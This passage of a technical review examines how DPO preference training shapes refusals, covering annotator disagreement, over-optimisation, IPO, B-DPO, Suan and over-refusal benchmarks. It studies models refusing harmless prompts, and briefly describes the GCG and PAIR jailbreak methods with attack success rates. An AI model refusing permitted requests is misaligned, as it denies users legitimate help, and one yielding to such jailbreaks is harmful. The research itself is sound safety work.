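Two annotators can each be consistent and still disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in two general preference datasets, in which three to five people had judged each pair. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases with only ties or slight preferences.

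The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to find the causes of disagreement, and often found more than one per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses contributed to only 14% and 24%, respectively. Most disagreements reflected differences in taste or in how annotators read an ambiguous prompt, which more careful annotation would not remove.

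Safety was a factor in 16% of the disputed pairs in MultiPref. In one, about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response rejected the idea and the other offered suggestions. Annotators disagreed about two different refusals in 20% of the disputed pairs, and about whether to refuse or comply in only 5%. This suggests that the labels on pairs of two refusals, which lowered refusal rates in Razin and colleagues' experiment, are often a matter of taste. It doesn't show that people find it easier to compare a refusal with a compliant response, because we don't know how common each type of pair was.

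Standard reward models did not reflect this disagreement. On HelpSteer2, a reward model trained on combined scores put the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained models to predict a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. These models identified divisive pairs better, and the best version predicted preferences as accurately as the standard models. A developer using ordinary DPO would have to identify divisive pairs before training.

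### What a single comparison discards

A comparison doesn't record how harmful each response is. PKU-SafeRLHF (Ji et al.) distinguishes minor harm, which people can recover from without outside help, from moderate harm, which usually requires professionals or the authorities, and severe harm, which affects whole groups and may require a national response. With "safe" as a fourth grade, two responses can have 16 combinations of grades. Four are ties, and in the other 12 one response is milder, but in six of those the milder response is still harmful. If annotators pick the milder response, all 12 combinations produce the same kind of label, whether the choice is between a refusal and bomb-making instructions or between two insults of different strength.

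A forced choice also hides ties, which made up 42% of the clinicians' harmlessness judgements. DPO could skip tied pairs if the dataset marked them. A forced choice also doesn't record why the annotator preferred one answer. In the garden weeds example, one annotator might reject an answer because it recommends a dangerous herbicide and another because it is too long, but the two pairs would look the same in training.

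Finally, a combined label doesn't record who disagreed. When ten people split six to four, all ten may be unsure, or six may be certain of one answer and four of the other. The four could have good reason to see a harm that the others miss. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups had recognisable kinds of content that they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A majority vote removes those judgements from the data. *PluriHarms* also found that education and experience of toxic content helped explain who disagreed about which prompts, although Ghafouri and colleagues could not predict who would be inconsistent.

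### How much averaging and guidelines recover

Defenders of comparisons can reply that no single label has to be reliable, because training uses thousands of them. If each annotator is right 73% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 82% of the time, a majority of five 88% and a majority of seven 91%. On the earlier assumptions, matching the accuracy of one person's safety label would take seven comparisons.

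DPO can also average out labelling errors without a vote on each pair, because scattered errors lower the best margin but don't change the direction of training. If 27% of labels are wrong, the best margin is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. With a beta of 0.1, this still favours the better response by about 10 nats.

Individual votes are worth keeping because they show how divided the annotators were. If three of five annotators prefer one response, training on all five votes gives a best margin of log(3/2), about 0.4. If a single majority label replaces those votes, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, just as it would if all five had agreed. Repeated comparisons can therefore recover degrees of preference, including some information about severity, but they can't supply a threshold for safety. Ji and colleagues report that their cost model's scores matched human grades of severity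 and that its zero point fell at the boundary between safe and unsafe, but they had trained that model on safety labels as well as comparisons.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct evidence for keeping individual raters' votes. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated 1,761 prompts and responses, most of which had about three raters each. The researchers then used the toxicity ratings to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, varying only how they handled disagreement between raters.

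| Training data | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept separately | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Only items with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Some of that advantage could come from more training data, since this method used all 5,475 toxicity ratings. Training only on items with full agreement discarded most of the dataset, because raters differed on about 85% of items. Averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping them all, and it is a fairer comparison with majority voting because both give at most one label per item. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than yes-or-no ratings, which suggests that the degree of harm is useful information. But the prompts all concerned gender, and the experiment measured toxicity rather than refusals. Ali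 and colleagues started from ratings of single responses, so they did not test whether averaging improves side-by-side comparisons.

Averaging can't remove errors that people share. If most annotators prefer longer answers, a model will learn that preference more firmly from a thousand comparisons than from ten. The Chatbot Arena votes have the same problem, since more votes would only confirm that voters prefer an answer to a refusal.

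Clearer instructions can correct some shared errors. In the first two weeks of the BeaverTails project, the researchers rejected every batch of annotations. Crowdworkers were judging safety and ranking responses in a single step, and they disagreed with the researchers about what counts as a harmless reply to a harmful prompt. Ji and colleagues then split the task in two, so that workers checked for 14 categories of harm before ranking the responses. Over two months, agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers combined human and AI annotation and report greater consistency, although people who rely on the same AI model may also copy its mistakes.

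The quality checks measured whether annotators followed the researchers' standard, which could itself be wrong. The improvement also seems to have helped safety labels more than comparisons. The 60.91% agreement on harmlessness comes from the two-stage process, after the researchers had already clarified the task.

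## Does longer or stronger training make safety behaviour worse?

Longer or stronger DPO training can make a model's answers worse while the loss keeps improving. Stronger training usually means a lower beta, which lets the model move further from the reference model. The clearest evidence is about summary quality, and researchers have tested the effect on refusals much less thoroughly.

Over-optimisation of this kind is easy to confuse with two other problems, overfitting and drift. A model overfits when it learns features of its training pairs that don't carry over to new prompts. Drift is a change from the reference model that is unrelated to the preferences in the training pairs, such as clumsier prose after training on refusals. Each can happen alone. A model that has memorised its training refusals is overfitted, but it is over-optimised only if it now handles harmful requests worse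 than it did earlier in training. Drift can be harmless, as when a model starts using shorter sentences.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In the two-stage method, over-optimisation happens when the model being trained exploits the reward model's errors. DPO has no separate reward model, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trace its over-optimisation to the responses missing from the data. DPO gives every possible response an implied reward, which is beta times the change in its log-probability since the start of training. The preference pairs constrain only the differences in implied reward between responses in the data. The implied rewards of all other responses depend on how the model generalises.

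Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference model. Two annotators compare the same two responses and disagree. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever those two responses have equal probability. The model could give each of them 50%, or it could give each almost nothing and the third response nearly 100%. If the two are refusals in different tones and the third is a set of break-in instructions, a safe model and a dangerous one have the same loss. Likelihood displacement is possible for the same reason, since the loss depends on the ratio of the two compared responses' probabilities and not on their total.

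Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small neural network to choose paths through a branching tree, using a single preference between two paths. DPO and two related methods moved substantial probability to paths outside the pair. The DPO results were noisy, which fits the argument that many different models can minimise the same loss.

### Quality peaked early in training

Their main experiments used Pythia, an older family of open models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs and seven values of beta. They compared DPO with the fixed-gap method IPO and with SLiC, whose loss is zero once the margin reaches 1. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 unseen posts with the dataset's own summaries. They measured quality by win rate, the share of these comparisons a model won, and distance from the reference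 model by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as divergence increased. When the penalty was weak, the win rate in most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of a single pass over the data, then declined as divergence kept growing. Memorising repeated examples can't explain such an early decline, because the model had not yet seen any pair twice.

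A formula from earlier research on reinforcement learning fitted the results well. With *d* for the square root of the divergence, and *a* and *b* for constants fitted to the data, quality follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

This curve peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1), after which moving further from the reference model lowers quality. It had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in *d* fit about as well. The results therefore show a peak but don't prove that quality declines for the same reason in DPO and reinforcement learning.

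The smallest model moved furthest from the reference model and over-optimised almost immediately. The largest was more resistant, and with IPO it showed little or no over-optimisation. If this trend continues, today's much larger models may be less vulnerable, but Rafailov and colleagues lacked the resources to test them.

Within each model size, neither the share of pairs that a model ranked correctly nor its loss was clearly related to its win rate, so neither measure could reliably detect the decline. Correcting for response length, which DPO often increases, did not remove the decline.

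None of these experiments tested safety. The researchers also trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on HH-RLHF and found a similar pattern, but they again measured only GPT-4's preferences, not refusals or unsafe answers. A model could write worse answers while refusing just as reliably, or look safe only because its text had collapsed, as in Cherednichenko and Klypa's run with beta at 0.01.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* that performance can fall as a model moves away from the reference model. They multiply the loss by a ratio that accounts for the reference model's distribution and cap the ratio to keep training stable. They report that this reduces over-optimisation, especially when the original penalty is weak.

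### Certain preferences cancel beta

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that if one response is always preferred to the other, beta has no effect on DPO's theoretical optimum.

The argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model. If people prefer the chosen response with probability *p*, the difference between the two rewards must be

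$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The formula for the best model then gives the odds of the rejected response against the chosen one:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \, \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The reward difference grows without limit as *p* approaches 1 and is infinite at *p* = 1. Dividing it by any beta still gives infinity, so the rejected response ends with zero probability. The table shows how far the best model shifts the log-odds towards the chosen response.

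| Share preferring the chosen response | Reward difference | Shift with beta 0.1 (nats) | Shift with beta 1 (nats) | Shift with beta 10 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 29 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

Preferences can look certain when they aren't. If 80% of people would prefer one response, three annotators will still all agree about half the time. In a dataset with one label per pair, every preference looks certain because there is no second annotator to disagree.

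The two-stage method is less prone to this problem. Its reward model would also need infinite rewards to fit such data perfectly, but in practice it underfits and gives finite ones. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting keeps the language model close to the reference model, and that DPO loses this protection by removing the reward model.

Safety pairs are especially likely to produce preferences in which one response always wins. For example, the BeaverTails ranking rule always places a safe response above an unsafe one. Kim and colleagues designed SafeDPO to reach the resulting optimum, in which unsafe responses have zero probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues regard the same result as a loss of regularisation, because the reference model no longer restrains the trained model as it should.

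Both positions make sense for different pairs. When a user asks for help breaking into an email account, a developer has no reason to preserve any probability of the harmful answer. But if one annotator prefers a refusal with reasons to a flat refusal, the same argument implies that training drives the probability of the flat refusal to zero, even though it is safe. SafeDPO has this problem too, because it keeps pairs of two safe responses with only one comparison for each. Even when a pair has one safe and one harmful response, eliminating one set of break-in instructions doesn't determine the probability of the many other ways of writing them.

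The argument assumes unlimited training and a model that can adjust the probability of each response separately. Real training stops early, so beta still matters. To reach a margin of 5, DPO must shift the log-odds by 50 nats when beta is 0.1, but by only 10 nats when beta is 0.5. In the Reddit experiments, beta clearly affected how far the models had moved by the end of training. When one response is always preferred, beta therefore limits how fast the model moves but not how far it can eventually go, which is one reason to expect longer training to carry more risk.

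### A fixed target for the gap

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' solution, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), defines a response's reward as the probability that people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative, so the reward cannot exceed 1.

Suppose a prompt has two responses, each equally likely to be drawn as the alternative, and people always prefer the safe one. The safe response beats the unsafe one every time and counts as beating a copy of itself half the time, so its reward is 0.75. The unsafe response's reward is 0.25. The difference is 0.5 instead of infinity, and dividing it by beta gives the best shift in log-odds. The loss for a pair, leaving out a constant factor, is the squared distance from that target:

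$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

With beta at 0.1, IPO's target for *h* is 5 nats. If a refusal has lost 2 nats and a harmful answer has lost 25, *h* is 23. DPO still pushes the two responses further apart, though weakly, whereas IPO pushes them back together. The version of IPO in the Reddit experiments doubles the target to 10 nats.

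A finite gap leaves some risk. If a model starts with an 80% chance of giving the harmful answer and a 20% chance of refusing, a shift of 5 nats still leaves a 2.6% chance of the harmful answer, approximately. Lowering beta to 0.05 doubles the target shift and reduces that chance to about 0.02%. IPO lets developers control the gap, but they have to choose between staying near the reference model and almost eliminating the harmful answer. With one label per pair, the target is also the same for a dangerous answer as for a slightly awkward refusal.

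IPO can still make refusals less likely, because its target applies only to the margin between the two responses. For example, if the refusal's log-probability falls by 2 nats and the harmful answer's falls by 7, a 5-nat target is met exactly. This may be why IPO also reduced refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on artificial problems with three or four possible responses and no language model. In a test with three consistently ranked responses, DPO always ended up choosing the top one, whatever the value of beta. IPO stayed close to the reference model when beta was high. The Reddit experiments used real language models and give some support, but neither study shows that IPO makes refusals more reliable.

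### A near-zero loss with poor safety

A model can fit its preference pairs almost perfectly and still answer harmful requests. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this in *More is Less* when they compared sources of training responses. They fine-tuned six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on general and safety data, then trained each by DPO for three passes over 10,000 pairs. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF and were the same for every response source.

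In one version, GPT-4o wrote the chosen response and the model in training wrote the rejected one. In another, the model in training wrote several responses, and a reward model picked the best and worst. Wang and colleagues also tried the dataset's original human-labelled pairs and a pool of responses from 11 models, again ranked by a reward model. They tested each trained model on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the answer the highest of five harm scores. The table shows the attack success rates in percent.

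| Model | GPT-4o chosen, own response rejected | Human-labelled pairs | Pool of 11 models, ranked | Own responses, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53 | 22 | 25 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 27 | 30 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52 | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 66 | 35 | 30 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66 | 41 | 39 | 29 |
| Mean | 54 | 26 | 22 | 14 |

The training loss suggested the opposite. It fell almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there when the models trained on GPT-4o's answers, but remained fairly high and declined slowly when they trained on their own responses.

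Wang and colleagues suspected that the models were learning to recognise GPT-4o's style. They trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped in the self-generated pairs. Across all the models and datasets, attack success was lowest when the pairs were moderately hard for the classifier to separate. Models may learn only style from pairs that are too easy to separate, while pairs that are nearly impossible to separate may contain too little information about safety.

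The researchers could not identify which stylistic feature was responsible. They paired responses chosen by people with a model's own rejected responses, which gave an attack success rate of 51%. The rate was 49% when they matched average lengths, 60% when they removed formatting marks, and 53% when they matched the responses' relevance to the prompt.

Labelling may explain more of the result than style does. GPT-4o's response was always the chosen one, even if the model's own response was equally safe or safer, whereas a reward model ranked the self-generated pairs. Pairs from the ranked pool of 11 models closed about four fifths of the gap between the GPT-4o pairs and the self-generated ones, although many of them still mixed responses from different models. The Egida pairs also mixed responses from different models, yet they made models safer, perhaps because the researchers had checked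 which responses were safe.

The result also depends on how attacks are scored. When Wang and colleagues instead counted every answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, Llama 2's attack success rate was 64% after training on GPT-4o's answers and 66% after training on its own. The model trained on its own answers therefore often avoided the most harmful kind of answer without clearly refusing. In the other five models, self-generated pairs still gave lower rates.

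If the models learned style in place of safety, they overfitted. The results aren't evidence of over-optimisation, because Wang and colleagues report no attack success rates from before DPO or from different points during training. The GPT-4o pairs may have made the models less safe, or may just have improved their safety less than other pairs did. General benchmarks would not have revealed the difference in safety between training sets, since each model's average score varied by at most two points between them.

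*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three failed attempts to use DPO to teach refusals to *Manacá*, a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1 billion parameters. In one, the model ranked the training pairs almost perfectly but refused none of the 16 harmful requests held out for testing. In another, it also reached near-perfect training scores, but its replies did not change, even to prompts it had trained on.

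This happens because DPO compares two complete responses, while a user sees only what the model generates. Suppose a particular refusal starts with a probability of one in a billion. Training could raise its log-probability by 10 nats and lower that of a harmful answer by 10 nats, which reduces the loss to 0.127 with beta at 0.1. The refusal would still appear only about once in 45,000 attempts. A model that keeps complying as before has failed to learn, although the paper describes one of its failures as over-optimisation. The model also kept complying on training prompts, so overfitting doesn't explain the failure either.

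### Balancing the two responses

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that safety training overfits because a model finds one response in a pair easier to learn than the other. Their method, B-DPO, measures this difference with an estimate of mutual information:

$$I(x,y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x)$$

*H*(*y*) is the model's average uncertainty per token of a response without the prompt, and *H*(*y* | *x*) is the same uncertainty with the prompt. A high value means the prompt makes the model much more certain of its response. Zhao and colleagues call this comprehension, though a model may be certain of a stock refusal without understanding the prompt.

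In a sample of 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, half with harmful requests and half with harmless ones, the chosen responses to harmful requests tended to have higher measured values than the rejected ones. The pattern tended to reverse for harmless requests.

To find out whether this imbalance matters, the researchers split the pairs at the median difference and trained models on each half with ordinary DPO. Training on the more unbalanced half produced larger margins but poorer safety. On Mistral 7B, the model trained on the balanced half did 1.28 percentage points better on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests, and 4 points (eight prompts) better on XSTest's unsafe prompts. This pattern is consistent with overfitting, but the gap is small, so the evidence is modest.

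B-DPO uses all the pairs and gives the two responses different weights. With δ again standing for a change in log-probability, its margin is

$$m = \beta \big(\lambda_w \delta_w - \lambda_l \delta_l\big), \qquad \lambda_w = \frac{2 I_l^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha} + I_l^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2 I_w^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha} + I_l^{\alpha}}$$

where *I_w* and *I_l* are the mutual information of the chosen and rejected responses, and α, set to 1.5, controls the strength of the correction. Equal values give both responses a weight of 1, as in DPO. If a refusal's value is twice that of the harmful answer, its weight falls to 0.52 and the harmful answer's rises to 1.48. A further factor rescales each update so that its overall strength matches ordinary DPO.

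The table gives the percentage of safe answers before training, after ordinary DPO and after B-DPO. GCG adds an optimised string to a harmful request, and PAIR uses another model to reword the request repeatedly.

| Model | Training | StrongREJECT | XSTest, unsafe prompts | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | None | 80.5 | 82.5 | 97.4 | 58 |
| Qwen2 7B | DPO | 84.0 | 81.5 | 93.5 | 76 |
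| Qwen2 7B | B-DPO | 92.0 | 84.5 | 98.6 | 80 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 47.1 | 75.0 | 77.0 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 70.3 | 79.0 | 65.3 | 72 |
| Mistral 7B | B-DPO | 73.5 | 82.5 | 81.8 | 80 |
| Vicuna 7B | None | 67.5 | 80.5 | 75.4 | 44 |
| Vicuna 7B | DPO | 78.9 | 82.0 | 90.5 | 56 |
| Vicuna 7B | B-DPO | 85.6 | 87.5 | 90.9 | 58 |

Ordinary DPO made Mistral much safer on plain harmful requests and under PAIR, but less safe under GCG. B-DPO avoided that decline and did better than DPO on every safety test, with little change in general ability. However, some of the gains are small. Vicuna's two-point gain under PAIR is a difference of one request out of 50. The GCG attacks came from only 25 requests.

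Tests of B-DPO's components, all on Qwen2, only partly support the diagnosis. The weights alone raised the StrongREJECT score by 1.3 points over DPO and the rescaling factor alone by 2.6, while the two together raised it by 8.0. The researchers also compared values of α on StrongREJECT, so the gains on that test may be somewhat inflated.

The weights could even encourage likelihood displacement. If the refusal and the harmful answer in the earlier example both lose 10 nats, DPO's margin stays at zero, but B-DPO's rises to 0.96. Zhao and colleagues trained all their models for a single pass, so they did not test whether B-DPO makes longer training safer. They also left out XSTest's safe prompts, and some of the improvement may have come with more over-refusal.

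### Safer but less fluent text

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example of drift. Its method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains a prefix, equivalent to 50 tokens, that goes in front of every prompt. In the DPO stage, a safer model supplies the chosen responses and the original model supplies the rejected ones.

DPO alone made the text less toxic but sharply raised its perplexity, a measure of how surprising text is to another language model. High perplexity often means the text is unnatural. Supervised fine-tuning alone kept the text fluent but left it almost as toxic as before. Fine-tuning first and then applying DPO reduced toxicity while largely preserving fluency. None of the preference pairs favoured awkward writing, so the loss of fluency was drift. However, the 50-token prefix trained here may drift differently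 from a fully trained model.

The combined method still reduced fluency. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share that produced at least one toxic response fell from 99.2% to 12.5% for Llama 2 7B, but perplexity rose from 8.7 to 10.9. Llama 3 8B did worse on both measures: its toxic share was 45.8%, and its perplexity rose from 8.0 to 14.4. Arif and colleagues also tried betas of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, and found a trade-off between safety and fluency. They considered 0.3 the best compromise because it halved toxicity with a modest loss of fluency.

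Drift can also look like an improvement in safety. When the researchers trained a prefix only to reduce gender bias, the share of prompts that produced toxic text fell from 100% to zero. But the text had become highly repetitive, so they did not count this as a real safety gain.

Further training on a different goal can also undo earlier progress. A prefix trained to reduce toxicity lowered the toxic share to 43%, but the share rose to 58% after the researchers trained the same prefix to reduce gender bias. Mixing toxicity examples into the second round of training did not prevent the rise.

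## Is over-refusal caused by the loss or by the data?

Training a model with DPO to refuse harmful requests often makes it refuse more harmless ones too. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that DPO made a model that had already learned to reason about safety policies safer, but reduced the share of harmless prompts it handled correctly from 91.84% to 80.67%. The paper attributes the drop to further safety training of an already safe model, which doesn't settle whether the loss or the data was responsible. The loss may have kept widening the margin on pairs the model already ranked correctly, which would call for changing the loss. Alternatively, the pairs may have done too little to teach the model to answer harmless requests that look risky, which would call for new data. Research on supervised fine-tuning suggests a third explanation, that training on harmful prompts makes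 refusals of similar harmless prompts more likely even when every label is correct.

### A loss that eases off

Cherednichenko and Klypa attribute over-refusal to the loss. Under DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, even if the model already strongly prefers the refusal.

Their alternative, Suan, has two separate parts. The first is a preference term:

$$\mathcal{L}_P = -\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + \tau\big)$$

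This term does not use the reference model, so it depends only on the two responses' current probabilities. The weight on a pair's update is σ(log π_θ(*y_l*) − log π_θ(*y_w*) − τ). If the two responses are equally probable, the weight is 0.27 with τ at 1, and would be 0.5 without this offset. SafeDPO's safety margin Δ has the same position in its formula but the opposite sign, so it increases the weight where Suan's offset reduces it. The table compares the weights on a mixed pair at the first update, omitting the factor of beta that also multiplies the DPO and SafeDPO updates.

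| Before training | DPO | SafeDPO, Δ = 10 | Suan, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal 5 nats more probable | 0.5 | 0.99995 | 0.002 |
| Equally probable | 0.5 | 0.99995 | 0.27 |
| Harmful answer 5 nats more probable | 0.5 | 0.99995 | 0.98 |

The second part of Suan is a regulariser, which keeps both responses close to their original probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \sum_{y \in \{y_w, y_l\}} \log \cosh\!\left(\frac{1}{2} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

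The total loss is the preference term plus beta times the regulariser. Unlike the DPO loss, it rises if both responses lose the same share of their original probability, because the regulariser penalises each change separately. The total loss can still fall if the rejected response loses a larger share than the preferred one. The regulariser's gradient with respect to each response's log-probability is at most half of beta, so it can't outweigh the preference term's gradient on a pair that the model still ranks wrongly.

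Suppose τ is 1, beta is 0.1, and each log-probability can move freely. If the harmful answer starts 5 nats ahead, the two forces balance once the refusal has gained 3.5 nats and the harmful answer has lost 3.5, which puts the refusal 2 nats ahead. If the refusal starts 5 nats ahead, each response moves by less than a tenth of a nat. DPO has no such stopping point when the safe response always wins, and its weight on the pair where the refusal starts ahead would fall to 0.002 only after a relative shift of 60 nats.

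The preference term has a weakness because it compares the total log-probabilities of whole responses. A 15-token refusal at 1 nat per token has a log-probability of −15, while 200 tokens of instructions at half a nat per token have a log-probability of −100. Suan would barely train on this pair because the refusal already has a much higher log-probability. But the model might still comply most of the time, since the same instructions can be worded in a huge number of ways. DPO avoids this problem by comparing each response's log-probability with its log-probability under the reference model.

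### Eight models, four losses

Cherednichenko and Klypa tested Suan on eight base models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. They fine-tuned each on general instructions, then trained it for one pass over PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. The table averages results over the eight models, and averages attack success over four sets of harmful prompts as well. Another model scored helpfulness from 1 to 5 on answers to AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions.

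| Training | Attack success (%) | XSTest over-refusal (%) | OR-Bench over-refusal (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 41.8 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 6.1 | 25.3 | 31.7 | 3.9 |
| IPO | 26.1 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6 | 17.7 | 20.6 | 3.2 |
| Suan | 11.7 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Every model refused far fewer harmless prompts when trained with Suan than with DPO, but the average attack success rate was almost twice as high. Weaker training alone doesn't explain the improvement, because IPO had about the same over-refusal rate as Suan but more than double the attack success rate.

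In one OR-Bench prompt, the user asks how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes. After DPO, Mistral refused, calling this malicious and illegal, and then repeated the refusal word for word. After SafeDPO, it answered that such a virus was impossible. After Suan, it listed general steps, such as testing on a virtual machine.

SafeDPO pushes harder on pairs than DPO does, but it over-refused more than DPO in only one of the eight models, Gemma 2. This doesn't fit the simplest case against the loss, that pushing harder on pairs causes over-refusal. In Kim and colleagues' XSTest results, however, SafeDPO over-refused about three times as often as DPO on harmlessness comparisons, so something besides the formula must explain the reversal. SafeDPO's low helpfulness scores suggest that some of its output may have been garbled, and garbled text may not be counted as a refusal.

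The data are another possible cause of over-refusal. Cherednichenko and Klypa appear to have made DPO's pairs by matching safe responses with unsafe ones. These pairs can't favour a helpful answer over a refusal, because the rejected response is always unsafe. SafeDPO's rule also keeps pairs of two safe responses, some of which reward helpful answers. If the two methods used different pairs, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

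The evidence that the offset prevents over-refusal is weak. On Llama 3.1, XSTest over-refusal was 9.1% with τ at 0.5, 7.0% at 1 and 8.7% at 3. If the offset were responsible, over-refusal should have kept falling as τ increased. The test used only 100 of XSTest's safe prompts, so the differences amount to about two prompts. The experiment also left out τ = 0, so it doesn't show whether the offset is needed. The regulariser or the removal of the reference model from the preference term could be preventing most of the over-refusal.

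Cherednichenko and Klypa selected Suan's settings by experiment but left the rival methods at their published defaults, which may have favoured Suan. Their test of different betas on Llama 3.1 partly addresses this concern. Suan had lower over-refusal and better helpfulness than DPO and SafeDPO at every beta tested, and DPO's text collapsed at 0.01. Raising beta steadily kept Suan closer to the reference model, but did not predictably do so for DPO or SafeDPO. Still, beta has a different role in each loss, and the learning rate can matter as much. All the methods used the learning rate from supervised fine-tuning, and a lower one might have suited DPO better.

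The training conditions matter, because DPO does not always cause this much over-refusal. Kumar and colleagues also trained models on mixed pairs with the DPO loss, and those models refused very few harmless XSTest prompts. The models had about the same number of parameters, and many of their training pairs came from the same family of datasets.

### Over-refusal without the DPO loss

Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2024) showed in *POROver* that supervised fine-tuning alone can produce extreme over-refusal. They first trained Microsoft's 7-billion-parameter Phi-3 on 20,000 general instructions with answers by GPT-4o. The model then refused 15.7% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. When they repeated the training and added 2,000 harmful requests with safe replies by the older GPT-3.5, the rate was 94.4%. When they instead added 20,000 harmful requests with replies by GPT-4o, it was 45.2%.

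GPT-4o's safety set was also the larger of the two, but one would normally expect more refusals to cause more over-refusal. GPT-4o's replies also caused less over-refusal when the researchers used only 2,000 of them, although the model then remained less safe on OR-Bench's toxic prompts. Karaman and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's replies helped because they discussed each request in more detail.

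They then used ordinary DPO to reduce the remaining over-refusal. They gave the model harmless but alarming prompts from a larger OR-Bench collection, after removing the test prompts, and found 2,013 that it refused. They used each refusal as the rejected response. For the chosen response, GPT-4o wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the most helpful one that complied.

The training set also included 166 pairs for harmful prompts, added to protect safety. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each of these pairs, and Llama Guard 2 had to rate one as almost certainly safe and the other as almost certainly unsafe. Overall, the training set had about twelve pairs that favoured answering for every one that favoured safety.

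| Stage | OR-Bench harmless prompts refused (%) | Safe answers to OR-Bench toxic prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | 15.7 | 92.2 |
| With 20,000 harmful requests and GPT-4o replies | 45.2 | 98.5 |
| After DPO on 2,179 pairs | 15.0 | 97.9 |

DPO returned over-refusal to the level of the model trained without safety data and kept most of the safety gain. Safety fell from 98.5% to 97.9%, a difference of about four prompts. General ability, as measured by AlpacaEval, did not change.

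These results show that over-refusal can arise without the DPO loss, and that the loss can reduce it if the pairs reward helpful answers. The reduction may be smaller on other kinds of prompt, because the training prompts came from the same collection as the main test. On XSTest, where the model already answered 92.8% of the safe prompts, the figure rose only to 94.0%, or three more prompts. The experiment also used only one model.

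Experiments described earlier also suggest that the data contribute to over-refusal. Lyu and Rahmani reduced over-refusal by relabelling the same pairs with Symbolic Preference Labeling, without changing the loss. In Chehbouni and colleagues' models, refusals were uneven across demographic groups in a way that roughly followed the contents of the training data, which we would not expect if the loss alone were at fault.

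### Who wrote the refusal

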